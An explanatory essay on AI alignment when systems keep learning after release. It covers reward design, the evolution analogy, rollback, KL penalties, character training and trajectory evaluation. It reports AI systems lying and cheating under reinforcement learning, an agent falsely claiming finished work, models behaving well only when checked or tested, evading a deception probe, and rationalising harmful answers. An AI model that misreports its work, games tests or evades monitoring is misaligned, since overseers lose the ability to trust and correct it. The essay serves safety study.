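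In principle, developers could train a small program to read an AI model's internal activations and subtract points from its reward when it recognises thoughts about deceiving someone. Their access to the network would give them an advantage over evolution, which had to build its thought-reader out of neurons that start without useful content. But a model trained on that score could learn to think about deception in ways the program doesn't recognise. Byrnes thinks human brains contain a rudimentary thought-reader that works well enough, which is one reason he wants to know how it is built.

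### When should the shaping stop?

Even with a well-designed reward, a developer must still choose how long it should keep changing what the learner wants. Byrnes describes two opposite risks. If the reward keeps shaping the learner's desires indefinitely, they fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. A system rewarded for positive human feedback might eventually kidnap people's families to get it. If the shaping stops early, the learner may keep desires that only roughly match what the developer intended, and apply them to situations the developer never considered.

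People show the second pattern when they avoid addictive drugs. The innate reward for taking the drug would be high, but many people expect to regret it and never try it. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own future reward for drinking. Most of us approve of that, but a designer who had meant the reward to control behaviour would be alarmed, because the learner's present wishes have overruled the reward.

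AI developers make this choice whenever they release a system, because freezing the weights stops the shaping and on-the-job reinforcement learning continues it. Byrnes considers a single stopping time too crude for the future systems he has in mind, which would learn much as the brain does. He suggests designers might instead limit changes to certain desires in certain situations, but he has no worked-out proposal.

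### The story of Ev

Byrnes also tells a story in which a designer called Ev takes evolution's place. Ev gives humans a set of sensible drives and leaves them alone. Ev returns 100,000 years later and finds that they have invented ice cream, video games and birth control.

Ice cream, video games and birth control can each satisfy a drive without achieving its purpose. Sweetness used to indicate fruit, and ice cream supplies more of it than any fruit does. A video game can provide the pleasure of mastering a skill without producing food or shelter. Birth control lets people have sex without having children.

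The ordinary comparison with evolution also uses these examples, but it is open to Pope's objections about slow selection and short lives. Ev's story avoids some of these objections because Ev writes the drives directly, as a developer writes a reward function, rather than searching slowly over genomes. Ev may even understand the drives perfectly. Things still go wrong because the learners invent options that did not exist when Ev chose the drives. Testing on the savannah would not have revealed a problem with rewarding sweetness, since nobody there could make ice cream.

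Pope's point about separate training runs also applies to ice cream, since people who grow up with it learn to like it. But this doesn't help Ev much, because Ev would still have needed to predict which foods people would invent.

Ev's long absence matters because Ev could have returned after a century, noticed the first sweet factories and adjusted the drive. Cursor's staff made a similar correction when they saw Composer making fewer edits. The story is therefore a better warning about agents that transform their surroundings between inspections than about a model whose developers revise the reward every few days. The story also depends on Ev still having the power to make changes on returning, and people who enjoyed ice cream might resist a designer who came to remove the pleasure from it.

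### Did evolution fail?

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who both write about AI, question whether Ev would have much to complain about. People still eat, form lasting bonds and have children. More than 8 billion of us are alive, compared with at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. By the usual measure of evolutionary success, a set of simple drives has worked very well, even in people who have never heard of genes.

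*Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* adds that failures such as obesity are surprisingly mild, and concludes that a badly aligned AI system would probably do nothing worse than mess up a kitchen. That doesn't follow, because someone who overeats mostly harms themselves and is about as strong and intelligent as the people around them. A more capable system, or one running in thousands of copies, could do far more harm with the same kind of flaw.

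Whether evolution succeeded depends partly on the aim we give it. Human drives have worked so far if the aim was a large population that feeds itself and raises children, but they failed if it was for each person to want as many descendants as possible, since hardly anyone wants that. Developers could accept the first kind of success in some products. An assistant that cared about its users for slightly odd reasons might serve them well for years. Developers would need to be more careful if they expected the assistant's circumstances to change as much as human life has since the invention of contraception.

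Belrose and Pope also argue that if a few crude drives are enough to produce recognisably human values, many other reward functions might produce them too, so developers wouldn't need to find the exact one. Byrnes agrees that human drives are simple compared with a large trained network, but replies that their simplicity doesn't help developers who don't know what the drives are.

Evolution found a reward function that makes a capable learner care about others, but this doesn't show how common such functions are. Let f be their share of all simple reward functions. If evolution tried N simple reward functions, it could expect about N × f successes, so one success is unsurprising as long as f is at least around 1/N. If N were a billion, f could be as low as one in a billion, and a developer who tried ten candidates at random would almost certainly fail. If f were one in five, the same developer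 would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

Birds and mammals evolved devoted care for their young separately, which supports the optimists because it suggests that rewards producing this kind of care can't be extremely rare. Concern for strangers, and for rules that nobody is enforcing, seems much less common among animals. Developers also choose candidate rewards with some thought, whereas mutations are random. But Byrnes points out that developers can't afford millions of large training runs, so they can search over only a few adjustable settings. He expects every candidate they could currently write down to produce a system indifferent to people.

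### Human text or reinforcement learning?

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides have different kinds of AI in mind. Belrose and Pope draw their examples from language models, which first learn to predict human writing. Byrnes mostly has in mind future systems that get nearly all their ability from reinforcement learning and planning, as he believes the brain does. In his 2023 reply, he said that if future AI were trained like the language models of the time, he would find many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, along with some pessimistic claims. He asked Belrose and Pope to disavow the essay for any other kind of system.

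Belrose refused, replying that the argument covers a wide range of designs, as long as developers adjust the network directly with gradient descent or something similar. Many readers had taken the essay to make a narrower claim.

| Question | Models trained mainly on human text | Systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers adjust every weight? | Yes | Yes, and Belrose considers this the decisive point |
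| Where does decent behaviour come from? | Largely from imitating human writing, then from feedback | From the reward, unless designers add another source |
| Would a behaviour-only reward lead to scheming? | Byrnes sees little sign of it from RLHF and is unsure about heavier training | Byrnes expects it |
| Does good behaviour in today's chatbots count as evidence? | Yes | Byrnes says no; Belrose thinks the argument still applies |

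The second row matters most for the comparison with evolution. After its initial training, a language model produces the text it predicts will come next, so it imitates considerate people without being rewarded for it. According to Byrnes, people imitate others because they want to, and that desire depends on rewards. If so, developers of language models have a source of decent behaviour that evolution never had, and can use it without rediscovering the circuits behind compassion. Belrose doubts that the difference between human and machine imitation matters for safety, and she denies that brains separate expectations from desires as cleanly as Byrnes claims.

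This advantage may shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that RLHF adds little to a model's abilities and would make it produce nonsense if developers didn't limit how much the weights could change. He is more worried about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. By the time he wrote, models trained this way had often lied and cheated. In his view, each further round of this training dilutes the good behaviour they learned from human text, although the damage has been limited so far because the training tasks are short.

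The lies told by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, are weak evidence for Byrnes's larger claim. As he says, they were obvious, and developers know how to train away obvious faults. A scheming model would behave well whenever anyone was checking, so a clean record can't settle the matter either.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving copies of one pretrained language model different amounts of reinforcement learning, with a checker that catches violations in some recognisable situations and misses them in others. If Byrnes is right, heavily trained copies should behave well where the checker works, but violations should increase with training where it doesn't. If Pope is right that punishing an act mainly discourages similar acts, violations should fall in both kinds of situation, at least while the two remain alike. Repeating the test with a system that had never been trained on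 human text would show how much of any good behaviour came from imitation.

A different experiment could test whether many different simple rewards would each produce helpful agents. Researchers could train small agents from scratch on a range of candidate social rewards, then measure how often the agents helped one another when helping earned no reward and nobody could see it. If a fifth of the candidates worked, Byrnes's search for the exact human circuits would look much less urgent. However, small agents might behave differently from large ones, and if they were too simple to deceive anyone, researchers would learn little about deception from the experiment.

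Systems that learn in use fall between the table's two columns and are moving toward the right-hand one. Composer began as a model of text and code, but Cursor has greatly expanded its training on synthetic tasks, and live use adds more reinforcement learning. Byrnes objected in 2023 that tests are of little use for a system that keeps learning, because even reading the morning newspaper changes it. Belrose answered that developers can include the learning in the test by letting the system learn for a while in different settings and checking the results. She added that unstable learning harms a system's abilities as well as its behavior, so developers should notice. The agent that falsely claimed to have finished its work is a difficult case for her argument, because its acceptance rate kept rising as it became less honest.

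## What can developers inspect, undo or retrain that evolution could not?

Evolution could shape what people learned only through drives fixed before birth. It had no way to inspect what a person had concluded, remove one bad memory or return the person to an earlier state. Developers can do some of this to an AI system, so a flawed reward need not do lasting damage if someone notices in time. Their options depend mainly on where the system stores what it has learned.

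| Lever | Context | Agent memory | Weight updates in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what the system has learned | Yes | Yes, if it is text | Only in small part |
| Delete one lesson | Yes | Yes, if no other note repeats it | No reliable method |
| Return to an earlier state | Start a new conversation | Empty or restore the memory | Load saved weights |
| Limit how far learning can go | Shorten the context | Cap the size of the memory | Penalise distance from the tested version |
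| Repeat character training | Weights have not drifted | Weights have not drifted | Possible after each update |
| Stop learning | End the conversation | Make the memory read-only | Freeze the weights |

### Reading and deleting

If the invoice agent has written "approve this supplier's bills without checking" in its notes, a person can find the sentence and delete it. Software can also screen notes before the agent saves them. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues point out that such a filter checks what the agent retains, whereas an input filter checks only what it reads. For example, the agent may draw a plainly wrong lesson from forty invoices that each look harmless.

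Deletion has to remove every copy of the lesson. Suppose the agent has also listed the supplier as trusted in a weekly summary and in a file it shares with other agents. Summaries are hard to trace back because they omit most of their source material. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how agents that run out of context compress hours of work into a few thousand tokens. Someone checking the summary might find "trusted supplier" with no hint that the claim came from the supplier. If a thousand agents share the memory, one deletion can correct them all, but only if none has already copied the lesson elsewhere.

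Some systems store memories as vectors, long lists of numbers that people can't read. A developer can delete a vector but may not know which one to delete. Cartridges, the compressed documents from Hazy Research, are easier to manage because each one is made from a known text. Subramani and colleagues worry most about unreadable memories that many copies of an agent share, because a bad lesson could spread without anyone being able to find it.

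Changes to a model's weights are even harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery that nobody can yet do reliably. It suggests a more modest form of inspection, in which researchers who had identified, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse dangerous requests could check after each update whether those features were still there. They might then catch a decline before it showed in the model's behaviour. But current methods for finding such features assume a network that doesn't change.

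### Going back to an earlier version

A developer who keeps copies of old weights can load one and undo every later change without understanding what those changes did. That makes restoring old weights more dependable than editing the current ones.

Rolling back to an earlier version also removes good changes along with bad ones. Cursor can release a version of Composer every five hours, or about 34 in a week. If a company on that schedule learned a week late that its agent had begun to make false claims about finishing its work, rolling back would also lose a week of real improvements. If training resumed with the same users and the same reward, the agent would probably pick up the habit again, because users would still accept the false claims more often. The rollback would give the company some time to fix the reward.

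Loading old weights does not reverse anything else, including payments the agent has made. The later version's notes stay in memory unless someone restores the memory too, and Menon and colleagues found that even capable models can continue the drift present in another model's history.

### Keeping updates within bounds

An update stored in a limited file of notes is bounded in the sense that deleting the file restores the system that developers tested. When training changes the weights instead, developers often limit the update with a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those of an earlier version.

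*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a tool-using agent from an existing model, GLM-5.2, with a KL penalty to hold it close to the frozen original. The developers say the penalty preserves general abilities. They also think it reasonable to expect less drift in what the model refuses to do, but say they have not rigorously tested that. They trained the model once, on a fixed set of data, so the report doesn't show how such a penalty performs during months of use.

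The agent that falsely claims to have finished its work can show what a penalty does. Users accepted the false claim 70 per cent of the time and the honest report 60 per cent. Suppose its developer now trains it to maximise:

average acceptance − K × KL(new version, tested version)

The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

new odds of the false claim = original odds × e^(0.1/K)

Without a penalty, training pushes the probability of the false claim towards 100 per cent. With one, if the odds start even, the probability stops at about 73 per cent when K is 0.1 and about 99 per cent when K is 0.02, so the smaller penalty barely limits it. A stronger penalty keeps the agent closer to the tested version but also prevents more of the useful learning.

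The penalty must also keep measuring change from the same version of the model. Suppose the developer instead compares each day's model with the previous day's, and each day's training reaches its optimum. With K at 0.1, the odds of the false claim then multiply by 2.7 every day. After five days its probability is back at 99 per cent, although no single day's change broke the limit.

Even with a fixed starting point, the penalty can miss a rare but dangerous change because it is an average over many situations. For example, an update might raise the chance of obeying a dangerous request from 0.1 to 99 per cent, but only in one conversation out of 10,000. The KL divergence in that conversation is about 6.8, which adds less than 0.001 to the average. The shift from 50 to 73 per cent in the other example has a divergence of 0.11, over a hundred times that contribution. Developers therefore need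 to measure harm as well as distance from the original. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a continual learning system, scores each trial on both its rate of misaligned answers and its KL divergence from the original.

A tiny update can also have a large effect. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models trained to behave safely until someone updated them. One training step on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, lowered their safety scores, which were still much lower after hundreds of steps. The same happened with Alpaca examples that had not been used to prepare the models. The experiment shows that a model can pass every test of its outward behaviour and still fail after one small update. It can't show how often this weakness arises by accident, because here it was built in on purpose.

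### Repeating character training

Character training is the part of a model's later training that gives it stable traits and values, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Subramani and colleagues have so far only proposed adding a little of it each day to a cycle like Cursor's, and the cycle Jackson and colleagues published has no such step.

One objection to retraining is its cost. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2026) says in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that reinforcement learning after a model's initial training is so large and expensive that it "cannot be done repeatedly". *TRACE* (2026) likewise calls it computationally prohibitive to repeat full safety training for every customised model, but describes a cheaper repair, a brief round of training on a few safety examples. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that small rounds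 of reinforcement learning are affordable, so Chan's claim seems right about the full process but too strong about small daily updates.

It is less certain whether a top-up would work. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well character training holds up when later training rewards conflicting behavior. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two, to prefer certain cheeses and to prefer America, made it easy to check that the model had learned the document. Then they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

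The original model's rate of harmful answers to such problems rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. Models with character training reached 60 per cent by then and had nearly caught up with the original model by step 120. In another version, the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts throughout. This version is the closest match to daily character training, and its rate still reached 65 per cent by step 120.

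A second experiment rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. They learned to cheat despite their character training, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. Some effects of the character training lasted. The models still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the programming ones, and learning to answer harmful requests hardly made them lie more.

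The models also learned to reason that their rules didn't cover a request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". They did this before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not return refusals to their earlier level.

Khursheed and colleagues studied one small model and rewarded bad behaviour far more consistently than a real product would. OpenAI reports a better result from a milder test, in which mixing a small share of training on good traits into ordinary reinforcement learning improved behaviour beyond the examples used. These results suggest that regular character training can help when customers' feedback is mostly harmless, but can't be relied on to counteract a reward that keeps reinforcing bad behaviour. In that case, the developer has to find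 and change the reward.

The right character for a system may also change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, notes that laws, norms and known failures all shift after release. It describes the task as meeting current preferences while penalising departures from behaviour that passed earlier checks. The system keeps its old mistakes if the penalty is too strong, and can lose values its developers wanted to keep if it is too weak.

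### Stopping

Developers can also stop a system from learning altogether by freezing its weights or making its memory read-only, or they can block updates from particular conversations. A system that stops learning goes out of date, so an assistant that stops in January won't know about software released in March.

Stopping the learning is easy for a product like Composer, which Cursor trains centrally, and much harder for an assistant like OpenClaw, which runs on people's own computers. Subramani and colleagues expect that once continual learning is common, someone will release open models whose updates have no bounds. Nobody could then recall the copies or make their owners switch off the learning.

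### The last-mover advantage

With a frozen model, developers do most safety training and testing last, so no later training can undo their work. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage. A system whose weights change in use loses this advantage, because it learns from customers' data after the safety training. Agent memory also weakens it, because the text that steers the model changes after testing, even though the weights do not.

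The Oxford essay illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot, which updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Over the next six months, it learns a lot about such flaws from talking to security researchers. Other users object to its refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons, so it learns to give way when people push back. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. The evaluators' findings are then out of date, even though no one has attacked CodeBot.

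Chan lists the methods that assume a fixed model. Developers use some of them to check a model, such as standard benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and the model cards that report the results. They use the others to train it, such as instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Learning in use makes the checks out of date and can overwrite the effects of the training. Chan notes that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can already weaken a model's safety training.

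Developers could test more often, but the number of versions to test grows quickly. In one of Chan's imagined futures, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates once a minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. The system could also learn from frequent tests, and might get better at passing them without becoming safer.

Chan is more hopeful about tests that remain valid as the facts change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. Developers could similarly give the invoice agent the same bill under two suppliers' names and check that it treats both alike. Chan cautions that researchers have not yet applied such tests to continual learning and that the tests probably won't be enough alone.

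Agents with long memories are also harder to test before release. Automated tools can run a model through thousands of scenarios, but Subramani and colleagues doubt that developers could convincingly imitate several months of memories in which each event led to the next. Developers sometimes leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's initial training data, but an agent that keeps learning could acquire it later, and a malicious user could supply it in pieces too small for a filter to catch.

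### Testing the path of learning

In 2026 Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, proposed that evaluators should study how a system changes as well as how it behaves at release. They write the chance of a particular response as:

p(response | z, input)

Here z is the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so one set of tests covers every user. If the system learns in use, z changes, so the same question can get a different answer next month, and two customers' copies can become different from each other.

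The state is too complicated to compare directly, so evaluators would track a "behavioural profile" of what the system can do and what it tends to do. For the invoice agent, they might run 200 copies through six simulated months with different clients and suppliers. At regular intervals they would suspend learning, so that the copies don't learn from the tests, and measure how accurately each copy files bills and how often it approves one without checking it. They would then let the learning continue.

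The results would show which profiles the system can reach and how likely each one is. Evaluators could also use these results to train a program that predicts which profile a deployed copy is heading toward, so that a developer could intervene early. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote a position paper without experiments, so there are no results yet. As an existing example of such prediction, they cite Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which covers only what a model learns within one context.

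They also name two obstacles. One is that small differences may grow, as they do in weather forecasts. If a difference between two copies doubled every session, a gap of one part in a million would reach full size after 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only ten sessions.

A system may also settle into several different stable patterns, some of which never appear in tests. Suppose one history in 1,000 leads the invoice agent to permanently stop checking bills. A trial with 200 copies would miss this about 82 per cent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), but among 100,000 customers, about 100 would have an agent that stopped checking. An attacker who knew which history to supply could cause this failure.

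Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how often either problem occurs in real systems and want evaluators to start finding out with today's agents. They also suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. A developer could limit how much a system learns between tests, or have it pause or undo its learning when forecasts become unreliable. A developer could also use an update rule that shrinks differences over time, so that copies that start out slightly different end up behaving alike. Such a rule would also make old lessons fade, including ones a customer wanted the agent to remember.
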